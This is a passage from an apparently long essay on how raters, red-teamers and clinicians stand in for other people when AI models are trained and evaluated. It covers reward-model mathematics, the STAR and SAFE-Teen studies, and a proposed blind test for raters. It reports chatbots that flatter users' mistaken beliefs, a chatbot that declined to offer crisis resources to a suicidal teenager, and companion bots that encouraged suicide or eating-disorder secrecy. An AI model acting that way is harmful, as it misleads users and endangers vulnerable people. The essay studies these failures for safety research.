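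Groups agree about most comments, so an estimator can score well by giving nearly the same figure for every group. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether estimators could predict which comments two groups disagreed about, and by how much. For men and non-binary people, human raters from those groups did better than three of the models. The raters' predicted differences correlated with the real ones at 0.31, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for those models. GPT-5.1 did about as well as the raters when it reasoned briefly or moderately. For women and men, people and the best models performed similarly. A correlation of 0.31 is modest, so the human raters also missed most of what set the groups apart.

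Amin and colleagues do not propose that models replace the people concerned. They expect human judgment to remain better for small, close-knit groups and for groups that appear rarely in training text. They also argue that when a decision has high stakes or depends on values, the people it affects may have a right to take part even if a model could predict their average answer. In practice, developers also need people's own ratings to know whether a model's steady estimate is accurate. The researchers could measure the models' errors only because dozens of women and men, and a smaller number of non-binary people, had rated each comment for themselves.

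### What a reward model learns from a mixed preference

Chatbot raters usually choose between two replies instead of estimating a percentage. The reward model uses the formula given earlier, σ(r(B) − r(A)), to turn the replies' scores into a predicted choice. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after the two who published it in 1952.

Suppose a share p of raters choose B. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, training fits that share exactly, which requires a score difference of

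r(B) − r(A) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 73% choose B, the difference is 1. More comparisons let the developer estimate p more precisely, but they don't change whose preference p reflects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for one bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It shows that if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and systematically favour replies that agree with the user, the ideal reward model will also favour agreement.

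An invented calculation shows how substitution would enter. Return to the 14-year-old who would prefer the warm reply A, and the adult rater who prefers the cooler reply B. Measure how much each of them values B over A on a common scale, so that the girl's difference is −1 and the rater's is +2. Suppose the rater gives weight 1 − λ to the girl's difference and λ to her own. The difference that drives her choice is then

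(1 − λ)(−1) + λ(2) = 3λ − 1.

| Weight on the rater's own preference (λ) | Learned score difference | Raters who choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | +2 | 88% |

Once λ exceeds one third, the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that the girl would have rejected. This can happen even if the rater gives the girl's preference more weight than her own, because the rater dislikes gushing software more than the girl likes warmth. If both felt equally strongly, λ would have to exceed one half.

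The calculation assumes that every rater has the same λ and the same tastes, and that any weight a rater takes from the girl's preference goes to the rater's own. The earlier model of surrogates let the two weights vary separately. The calculation also assumes that two people's preferences can be measured on one scale, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the reward model can fit this pair of replies exactly. There seems to be no published estimate of λ for chatbot raters, so the table shows only what would follow from a given value.

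Changing the first assumption moves the threshold a little. If some raters report the girl's preference faithfully and the rest report only their own, the reversal happens when the second group exceeds about 38% of raters.

A reward model generally doesn't learn the average of raters' preferences when the raters differ in ways that its training data doesn't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it instead ranks replies by Borda count, a term from voting theory for the average probability that a rater prefers a reply to the alternatives. The count reflects how often people prefer a reply, but may not reflect how much it matters to them.

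"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns from their feedback to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Students gain 1.2 units on average, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving the grant out. The raters all reported their preferences accurately, but the developer made the wealthy students proxies for the poorer ones by treating their answers as everyone's.

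### From a small lean to a frequent reply

The final stage of training can turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(c × score difference), where c increases as the developer reduces the penalty for drifting from the model's starting point.

Suppose the chatbot initially gives replies A and B equally often, and c is 4. If the raters faithfully report the girl's preference, B's share falls to about 2% after training. If λ is 0.5, 62% of raters choose B, and the trained chatbot gives reply B 88% of the time. These figures are also invented, and real training only approximates the ideal, but they illustrate how training can turn a slight lean in the data into a strong one.

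Shapira and colleagues tested part of this process on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers also had a chatbot produce several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

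The experiment did not examine the people whose choices had trained the reward models, so it can't show why those models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the reply that matches it. They conjecture that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies. Another rater may know that the user is wrong but choose the reply that seems kinder. If the user would have preferred agreement, that rater has represented the user's preference accurately, and the developer erred by treating the preferred reply as the better one.

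### Ratings without a stable preference

Both calculations assume that raters have a preference to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. They divide ratings into four kinds: genuine preferences, preferences people construct on the spot, ratings with no preference behind them, and errors in carrying out the task.

The paper measures how much a person's ratings of similar items vary. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, the scores that the same person gave to similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 36% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. For PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the figure is 20% in one analysis and 55% in another that counts far more pairs. One PRISM rater scored the same polite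 answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The explanations are the researchers' interpretation. They examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given very different scores to identical exchanges, and judged that 25 reflected no preference and 14 a constructed one. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common such ratings are overall. The researchers acknowledge that other readers might have classified some cases differently.

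The researchers also reported a bias, with the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scoring requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's scores. A rater who carefully distinguished mild requests from severe ones within a theme would therefore look inconsistent. The gap is real, but it doesn't establish that the lenient raters had less genuine preferences. The changes in majority verdicts are also hard to interpret, since 17 verdicts flipped when the researchers kept only the consistent half of the panel and 11 flipped when they kept only the inconsistent half.

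Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers repeat some items, vary the wording of others, and give less weight to raters who fail these checks. They leave open whether this would produce better reward models.

People are not fully consistent even about their own tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose which of two replies they would rather receive, and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same reply in 74% of cases where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The 59% isn't quite comparable to a coin toss, because participants could also answer "about the same". The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

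Random answers shrink the score differences a reward model learns, whereas substitution can reverse which option scores higher. If 73% of raters would choose B and then 40% of all raters start answering by coin toss, B's share falls to 64% and the learned score difference falls from 1 to about 0.57. B still scores higher as long as some raters don't toss coins.

Repeating items also would not catch a rater who substitutes their own preferences. An adult who dislikes gushing software will choose B both times. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about raters who interpret "helpful" in their own way and apply that interpretation every time; such raters pass every consistency test.

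### A rater's state of mind

A rater's preferences may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who spend long periods on distressing material come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, the preference data would partly reflect the raters' strain.

The paper does not measure this in people who rate chatbot replies. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material under pressure and with little support. The paper sets out a hypothesis, a mathematical argument and a plan for testing chatbots' replies. The most direct test would be to check whether raters' choices shift as their exposure to distressing material builds up, but this would need records that only companies hold.

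Suppose strain makes raters more likely to choose the comforting reply. Let f be the share of judgments made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability of that choice. The overall probability then rises by f × δ. If strain affects a fifth of judgments and adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the learned score difference between the two replies goes from 0 to 0.12. The shift remains even if raters work alone and their errors are uncorrelated, because strain pushes them all in the same direction.

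Correlation between raters may also lead developers to think they have more evidence than they do. If raters fall into groups of n, with a correlation of ρ between members of the same group, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent raters as the total number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are also illustrative. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has measured this correlation among chatbot raters.

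In the running example, the proposed effect would favour the warm reply A. A strained rater might choose it because she needed comfort herself, and her label would match the girl's preference only by coincidence.

### When raters agree

Developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of good data. In the invented example, two raters who faithfully reported the girl's mild preference would agree 61% of the time, while two who ignored her and reported their own stronger preference would agree 79% of the time. A developer who kept the data with higher agreement would keep labels that record the raters' preference instead of the girl's.

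Developers commonly hold back some of the comparisons during training and check how many of them the finished reward model predicts correctly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check can't reveal a bias shared by the whole pool of raters, because the bias affects the held-back comparisons too. In the example, a reward model that had learned to prefer B would predict most of the held-back choices correctly, and its errors would mainly be the few cases in which an adult had chosen what the girl wanted.

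Methods that look for disagreement among raters also miss errors that all the raters share. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The range widened where the data combined two conflicting goals, being helpful and refusing harmful requests. A wider range could alert a developer that some raters are expressing the girl's preferences while others are expressing their own. If all of them are expressing their own, the data doesn't contain that conflict.

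## Safety raters and red-teamers who stand in for vulnerable users

Red-teamers probe an AI system for harmful behaviour before or after release, and safety raters judge its answers. Both often stand in for people more vulnerable than themselves, such as children, patients, or members of groups targeted by hatred. Red-teamers decide what to try, so their tests can't reveal a harm that none of them tried to produce.

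### The harm that nobody looks for

Suppose an adult red-teamer is testing the chatbot that the 14-year-old uses. She looks for dangers that would alarm her, so she asks for bomb recipes and racist jokes. It doesn't occur to her to play a lonely girl who talks to the chatbot every night and has stopped seeing her friends. If the chatbot would encourage the girl to withdraw further, the tests won't show it.

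When a rater substitutes her own preference for that of the user she represents, she produces a wrong label, which someone could later discover by showing that user the same two replies. A red-teamer who does this leaves out conversations instead, so checking her dataset won't reveal the error, and every label in it may be correct. Extra raters wouldn't help because they only see the conversations that red-teamers have started.

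A red-teamer may also omit a test because she knows little about teenagers or because her instructions covered something else. But she substitutes her own preferences for those of users when she uses her own fears to decide what they need protection from.

An overall failure rate can hide how often a chatbot fails vulnerable users. Imagine that a chatbot fails 2% of tests about weapons and slurs but would fail 50% of tests about lonely teenagers. If all 1,000 tests concern weapons and slurs, the developer reports a failure rate of 2%. Replacing ten of them with tests about lonely teenagers raises the rate only to about 2.5%.

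### What red-teamers test and what users flag

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, note that most red-teamers in earlier projects identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and warn that attacks often reflect the attackers' own limited experience. They compared the topics of four sets of conversations. Three came from red-teaming by Anthropic, at the DEF CON hacker conference and for *STAR* itself. The fourth contained real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. The table gives each topic's share of each set, calculated from the published counts.

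| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic tests | DEF CON tests | STAR tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 6% | 3% | 42% |
| Medical and wellness | 4% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Passwords and account security | 3% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% |

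Nearly a third of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, which the red-teamers rarely covered. Some of that gap is harmless, because users also flag refusals and technical failures, and because STAR's red-teamers couldn't upload files as real users can. Flagged conversations also miss some harm, since a user who enjoys a damaging reply has no reason to flag it. Even so, the red-teamers mostly tested for things that few of these users had complained about.

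STAR shows how strongly instructions shape a test. Its 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Software gave each of them a random combination of instructions: which safety rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to try, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. The red-teamers chose only the topic. This makes coverage more even, but it also means that whoever writes the instructions makes many of the choices the proxies would otherwise make.

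Weidinger and colleagues' list included combinations of race and gender. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one race or one gender than another, but it was more likely to do so about some groups of women of colour. Researchers would have missed this if they had examined race and gender only separately. Weidinger and colleagues left out disability, age, religion and sexual orientation because they thought more complex combinations would overload the red-teamers, so they did not instruct anyone to look for hatred of disabled teenagers, for example.

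Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on each group, and outsiders carried out the rest. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between their success rates. That is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who does the red-teaming, because insiders and outsiders could succeed equally often but expose different failures. For example, two red-teamers might each succeed four times in ten, one with familiar slurs and the other with backhanded compliments that outsiders rarely notice.

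Parents and teenagers also seem to notice different dangers. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares what the two groups write about AI companions on Reddit. Teenagers described over-reliance, such as a peer who let a chatbot make everyday decisions. Parents described chatbots assisting self-destructive behaviour, including one that told a child how to hide an eating disorder. One parent found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history. The parents and teenagers came from different families, and people who post about AI companions may be unusual. But the examples suggest that parents would test for harms they can find in a chat log, and might overlook a slow loss of independence that teenagers see in one another.

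### Raters who belong to the targeted group

STAR also tested whether belonging to a group affects ratings. Two people read each conversation and rated, on a four-point scale, whether the chatbot had broken the rule. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. For hate speech and stereotypes, the raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected some ratings from outsiders.

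Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The size of the overall gap is uncertain because the paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither is possible if they flagged 41% under each rule. Only 17% of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so the two groups mostly judged different conversations.

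The raters' explanations help explain the numbers. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they more readily accepted a disclaimer or refusal as sufficient. An outsider looking for open hostility could miss what is offensive in a compliment that members of the group have heard too many times.

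In *ModelCitizens*, by contrast, outsiders usually erred by calling a post toxic when members of the targeted group considered it benign. Three members and three outsiders rated the toxicity of each of its 6,822 posts, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders were especially likely to overestimate toxicity in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw. The two kinds of error were more balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

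Some of the 27.5% must be due to chance, because three people are a small sample. If 70% of a group finds a post toxic, two panels of three from that group will reach different majority verdicts about a third of the time. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number, but it doesn't show that outsiders substituted their own preferences. They may have been trying to judge for the group and been cautious, or overestimated how easily women and LGBTQ+ people take offence.

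The choice of raters had a modest effect on a model trained on their labels. The researchers trained the same small Llama model on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 posts, treating the targeted group's verdict as correct. Accuracy rose from 64.3% before training to 72.3% with outsiders' labels and 75.2% with members' labels. The difference between the two trained versions is about 19 posts, and members' labels had an advantage because the test was also scored against members' verdicts. Outsiders' labels therefore produced most of the improvement, although a filter trained on them would probably repeat the outsiders' particular mistakes.

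Both kinds of error can hurt the people a filter is meant to protect. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) compared how 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans rated 200 social media comments on ten-point scales. The researchers considered 175 of the comments ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people.

| | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
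|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of ableist comments | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableism of ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Toxicity of other comments | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Ableism of other comments | 2.23 | 2.25 |

The two groups hardly differed on the other comments, so disabled raters were not harsher about everything. But everyone gave their own opinion, so the gap measures the error a developer would make by treating non-disabled people's ratings as disabled people's. It does not show how well non-disabled people could have predicted disabled people's ratings.

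AI models, now several generations old, scored some comments too low and others too high. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They gave an ableism score of 1.33 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still hurts them, while Claude gave it 6.6. A filter that relied on such scores would leave up the patronising remark and might remove the objection to a slur.

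### Company experts and a diverse crowd

Professional safety raters tend to be more cautious than the public, if Google's are typical. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic backgrounds each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. One of Google's trust and safety experts had also labelled each conversation, and other experts had checked the label.

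The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts alone called 30% of conversations unsafe, and the crowd's majority alone called 4% unsafe. A single "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or company policy was enough for an individual rater's verdict to count as "unsafe".

The experts may have recognised dangers that the public missed. But they also help write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been better at spotting breaches of their own rules, some of which concern matters like endorsing brands. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It also can't show what vulnerable users thought, because the researchers did not match raters to the people a conversation was about.

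A majority vote could also hide the views of the people most affected. The 104 raters included 23 Black people. If all 23 called a conversation unsafe and everyone else called it safe, the majority vote would be "safe", with 78% support. Aroyo and colleagues published every rating along with the rater's background, so other researchers can look for such splits. Most projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation, which is too few to show them.

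### Clinicians and parents as judges of chatbots

Clinicians and patients can like the same chatbot for different reasons. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Google researchers in which 802 American adults prepared for a medical appointment with either a chatbot that followed a structured plan or a simpler one. Clinicians rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured chatbot's conversations they reviewed, against 50.6% of the simpler one's. Among patients, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared afterwards, against 57.0% of those who used the simpler one.

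But clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. A developer could therefore have used clinicians to choose between the two chatbots, but not to find the conversations that left patients dissatisfied. Tan and colleagues tested for a correlation stronger than 0.30, so they could have missed a weaker one. The two groups also answered different questions. Patients reported how prepared, confident and satisfied they felt, while clinicians judged qualities such as safety and completeness and were not asked to predict the patients' answers.

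Other medical studies also have patients and professionals judge different things. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated whether answers were clear, trustworthy and reassuring, while medical professionals rated accuracy, style and precision. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), patients and physicians both assessed AI advice on type 2 diabetes, but the patients did not rate the exact answers that the physicians rated. The researchers concluded that patients compared AI with having no information, whereas physicians compared it with good clinical care. Dividing the work this way makes sense if the aim is to learn what each group knows best, but it doesn't show whether a physician can speak for a patient.

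Tests of mental health chatbots often don't compare raters' judgments with those of the users they stand in for. In *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025), psychotherapists read 48 conversations between a chatbot and artificial users and gave 44 of them the top score for safety. This is encouraging about obvious dangers, but no depressed young person took part in the conversations or judged them.

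The SAFE-Teen project gave clinicians a larger role. Twelve of them wrote and reviewed 106 scenarios, which they based on their patients, on common patterns in their practice or on plausible situations they invented. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and a second model scored the replies. Without special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. When a prompt told them that the user was a teenager and explained how to keep teenagers safe, they failed 24.9%. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents checked whether the simulated teenagers' messages were realistic.

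The clinicians were in effect choosing what to red-team, and they chose much better than the imaginary red-teamer who thought only of bombs and racist jokes. Their scenarios covered dependence on the chatbot, secrecy about self-harm and requests for a diagnosis. The researchers also drew on earlier work in which teenagers themselves named emotional dependency, harmful health advice and flattery as risks. But clinicians mostly meet young people who have reached a clinic or a counsellor, and may know less about those who never ask an adult for help.

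Parents know their own children better than safety raters do, but they also have to guess. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), parents rated how much various chatbot replies to children concerned them. Many considered even an accurate reply unsafe if they thought children were unlikely to understand it. Researchers could test that prediction by asking children to explain the reply. Children's answers would not settle whether they should receive the information at all, which is a different kind of judgment.

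### Safer is not the same as preferred

The best argument for expert proxies is that people in danger may not see the danger or may not want anyone to mention it. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where they appeared, with or without the teenager prompt. A suicidal teenager might like a chatbot that never asks about suicide, so developers who relied only on users' approval could train chatbots to stay silent.

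Mock and colleagues found this conflict in the reasoning some chatbots produce before they reply. In 6% of cases, the chatbot noted a risk in its reasoning but then skipped or postponed a step the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. One chatbot reasoned that since the user didn't want to tell anyone or call anywhere, it would not push resources. The automated judge failed 68% of such replies.

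The chatbot had done what the teenager said she wanted. The clinicians' standard is still easy to defend when someone may be about to die, because the wish to be left alone may pass and death is permanent. But it is a judgment about the teenager's welfare and should not be labeled as her preference.

The warm and cool replies to the 14-year-old are a harder case. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who chose the warm chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who chose the neutral one (their anxiety scores were 51.3 and 44.9, on a scale where 50 is average). The study measured preferences after a single reading and did not follow anyone afterward, so it can't show whether the adolescents most drawn to warmth are the most likely to become dependent on it or the most in need of comfort. A clinician who picks the cooler reply is predicting the girl's future and might be wrong.

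Professionals and users also disagree when the users are autistic adults, who have a stronger claim than children to decide for themselves. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which autistic participants preferred a chatbot's advice on workplace communication to a person's. Practitioners worried that the advice could be misleading or harmful, and noticed that it often assumed a non-autistic point of view. Both groups may be right, since the participants knew which adviser they found easier to use and the practitioners may have been better placed to foresee how a colleague would react. A single "quality" score that averaged their judgments would represent neither group.

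Experts often disagree about welfare too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the cases in which developers most want to defer to experts.

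In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third stressed cultural background. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts holds. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, and agreement scores of this kind can also be low because the answers were similar in quality. However, the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports similar disagreement in a larger group. Its 15 clinicians, who rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk, gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time and agreed least about whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action.

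An expert can also substitute her own preference. A psychiatrist who dislikes directive language may mark down a reply that most of her colleagues would consider safe. She would then represent her profession poorly, in addition to whatever she gets wrong about the patient.

A developer can avoid some of this confusion by recording the two judgments separately. In the running example, the dataset would record that the girl prefers A and that a professional considers B safer for her, along with the professional's occupation and reason. The developer might still train the chatbot to give B. But if later research showed that warmth doesn't harm lonely teenagers, the developer would know which labels to reconsider and what the girl had wanted.

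### Asking vulnerable people to review harmful material

Matching raters to the targeted group burdens its members with hateful material about their own group. The burden is heaviest in small groups, where each rater has to read more for the project to get equal coverage. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they had planned.

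STAR built in breaks and chances to opt out, and paid people for their time so that they had no reason to rush. *ModelCitizens* gave raters content warnings and a guide to mental health resources, and kept the work to under half an hour. These precautions are reasonable, but there seems to be no dedicated study of whether such work distresses members of targeted groups more than other raters, or of how well the precautions protect them.

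Excluding vulnerable people protects them from the task but leaves the proxies' judgments unchecked. Tan and colleagues excluded people with known mental health disorders from the trial of appointment preparation, so its reassuring safety results do not cover them. For some material there is little alternative to excluding vulnerable people, because no responsible researcher would ask a suicidal 14-year-old to compare replies about methods of suicide.

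When the material is milder, researchers can ask vulnerable people directly. With parents' consent, Kim and colleagues asked children as young as 11 which chatbot they preferred, and learned something they could not have learned from adults' ratings. People can also help to design a test without reading the worst replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that the developers of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, invited comments on it from people who had experienced mental illness or suicidal thoughts. Someone who has recovered is still a proxy for a person in crisis today, and may now be grateful for a question that she would have resented then, but she knows something about the experience that many clinicians don't.

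One member of a group can't speak for all of it. For *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), two autistic people judged whether 15 sentences were anti-autistic. In one sentence, both recognised the name of an organisation that most language models misread as a description of autistic speech. But they disagreed about three of the sentences. One was more cautious, while the other drew on knowledge of the autistic community's disputes over therapy and its organisations. Fifteen sentences are too few to estimate how often autistic people disagree, but a developer who hired only one of these two people would have received a different dataset depending on which one they chose.

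Members of a group also do not always prefer the work of other members. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled participants to compare comments on ableist language by trained disabled annotators with comments by GPT-4o. The participants agreed with both about equally. They preferred the AI's comments, which they found more consistent and accessible, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

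The same limits apply to red-teaming. An autistic red-teamer who holds a job and lives alone would probably think of tests that a non-autistic colleague would miss. But she would draw many of them from her own life, and might not think of the dangers facing an autistic 14-year-old or an autistic adult who depends on carers all day.

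## Testing raters for substitution and reducing it

A developer who hires raters from the right group still doesn't know whose preferences they report. Testers controlled what each partner knew and so showed that facilitators were writing the messages, and a developer could test raters in a similar way. Nobody appears to have published such a test of people who rate chatbot replies, so the design below is a proposal adapted from the message-passing tests.

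### A blind test for raters

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an adult rater can speak for a particular 14-year-old girl.

1. With her parents' consent, the girl privately chooses between two replies to each of more than 100 everyday messages. She does this again a week later, and the tester drops the pairs on which she changes her mind.
2. The rater, who never sees those answers, chooses the reply she would rather receive herself.
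3. On another day, the rater learns something about the girl, including her choices on a few other pairs, and predicts what she chose. The tester pays for correct predictions, so that the rater has no reason to enter what she thinks her employer would like.
4. The tester takes the pairs on which the girl and the rater chose differently, and counts how many predictions match each of them.

Some raters should predict before they choose for themselves, because an answer they have just given is easy to repeat.

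The girl answers twice because careless clicks would otherwise distort the score. Suppose she and the rater really agree on 70 of 100 pairs, but she clicks the wrong reply one time in ten. The tester would see about 34 disagreements, seven of them caused by slips. On those seven, the rater would seem to have reported her own taste even though she had judged the girl's correctly. A changed answer can also mean that the girl had no settled preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues consider common among people who rate AI output.

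The closest precedent is *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018). In several of its 25 experiments, people gave their own answers and predicted another person's, and that person answered too. Psychologists who study couples analyze such data with the Truth and Bias Model, which regresses one partner's judgment of the other's emotion on the other's actual emotion and on the judge's own. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* calls sensitivity (β) "tracking accuracy" and the projection weight (λ) "projection bias." In *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*, partners tracked each other's feelings, but their own feelings influenced their judgments substantially more.

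### An example with 40 disagreements

Suppose the girl and the rater choose the same reply on 60 pairs and different replies on 40. Of the rater's predictions for those 40 pairs, 28 match the rater's own choice and 12 match the girl's.

Luck is a poor explanation, since coin tosses would match the rater's choice 28 or more times in fewer than 1% of tests. The rater's predictions therefore followed her own choices more closely than the girl's. In the model used earlier for surrogates, λ exceeds β by 0.4 if the two kinds of reply are equally common in both sets of pairs.

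The 40 disagreements don't show how large either weight is. For that, the tester also needs the 60 agreements.

| Right on the 60 agreements | Right on the 40 disagreements | Total right | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 54 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 54 | 12 | 66 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 12 | 72 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the rater gets 42 right, her predictions carry no information about what sets the girl apart. If she gets 60 right, she projects more but knows something about the girl. Overall, the rater then does better than the 60 out of 100 she would score by always giving her own answer. A 28–12 split can therefore come from a fairly good predictor.

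Eyal and colleagues warn against testing only where the rater and the person represented are known to differ, because any drop in projection will then look like a better understanding of that person. If the rater in the middle row tossed a coin for every pair, her score would rise from 12 to about 20 on the disagreements but fall from 54 to about 30 on the agreements. A developer who looked only at the disagreements would wrongly conclude that she had become a better proxy.

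The split also doesn't show why the rater's predictions resemble her own choices. As with surrogates, any mistake on a disagreement looks like projection. Suppose the girl chose the warm reply in all 40 cases. A rater who mistakenly believes that teenagers dislike gushing would usually predict the cool one, even if she had set her own taste aside. The tester can guard against this by selecting disagreements so that the girl chose the warmer reply in half of them. Predictions based on the mistaken belief would then match the girl's choice about 20 times and the rater's about 20 times. The rater's choices and predictions could still share other causes, such as a joke that she misread both times.

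To show that a rater's own preference causes her predictions, a tester would have to change the preference and see whether the predictions change too. Orhun and Urminsky (2013) did this in part of their research on political and consumer decisions, *Conditional Projection*. They found that manipulating people's own ratings of the options affected what those people believed about others whose choices they already knew. A developer could randomly assign some raters to use a warm chatbot for a week, which might change their taste while telling them little about the girl.

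The blind test could also show that some raters aren't substituting their own preferences. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) had 73 people alternate between making choices and predicting someone else's. It compared the values that seemed to guide each person's choices with the values that person attributed to others, and found no significant correlations, the largest being 0.20. A sample of 73 could easily miss a modest effect, but the result gives reason not to assume that every proxy projects their own values onto the person they represent.

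### Swapping the represented person

A cheaper check is to keep the same two replies but change whom the raters speak for. One group of raters predicts what 14-year-olds would choose, and another predicts what their teachers would choose. Separate groups are better because a rater who sees both questions may invent a difference.

Suppose 70% of the teenagers and 50% of the teachers choose the warm reply. If raters predict 55% for both, they are ignoring which group they represent. If they predict 90% and 40%, they know which way the groups differ but exaggerate the difference. The check needs real answers from both groups because raters should predict the same figure for both when the groups agree.

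Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, applied a similar standard to language models. They told models to judge texts as a member of a given group, then compared the change in the ratings with the group's real deviation from the average. These are some of their results for models trained to follow instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Real deviation from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
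|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

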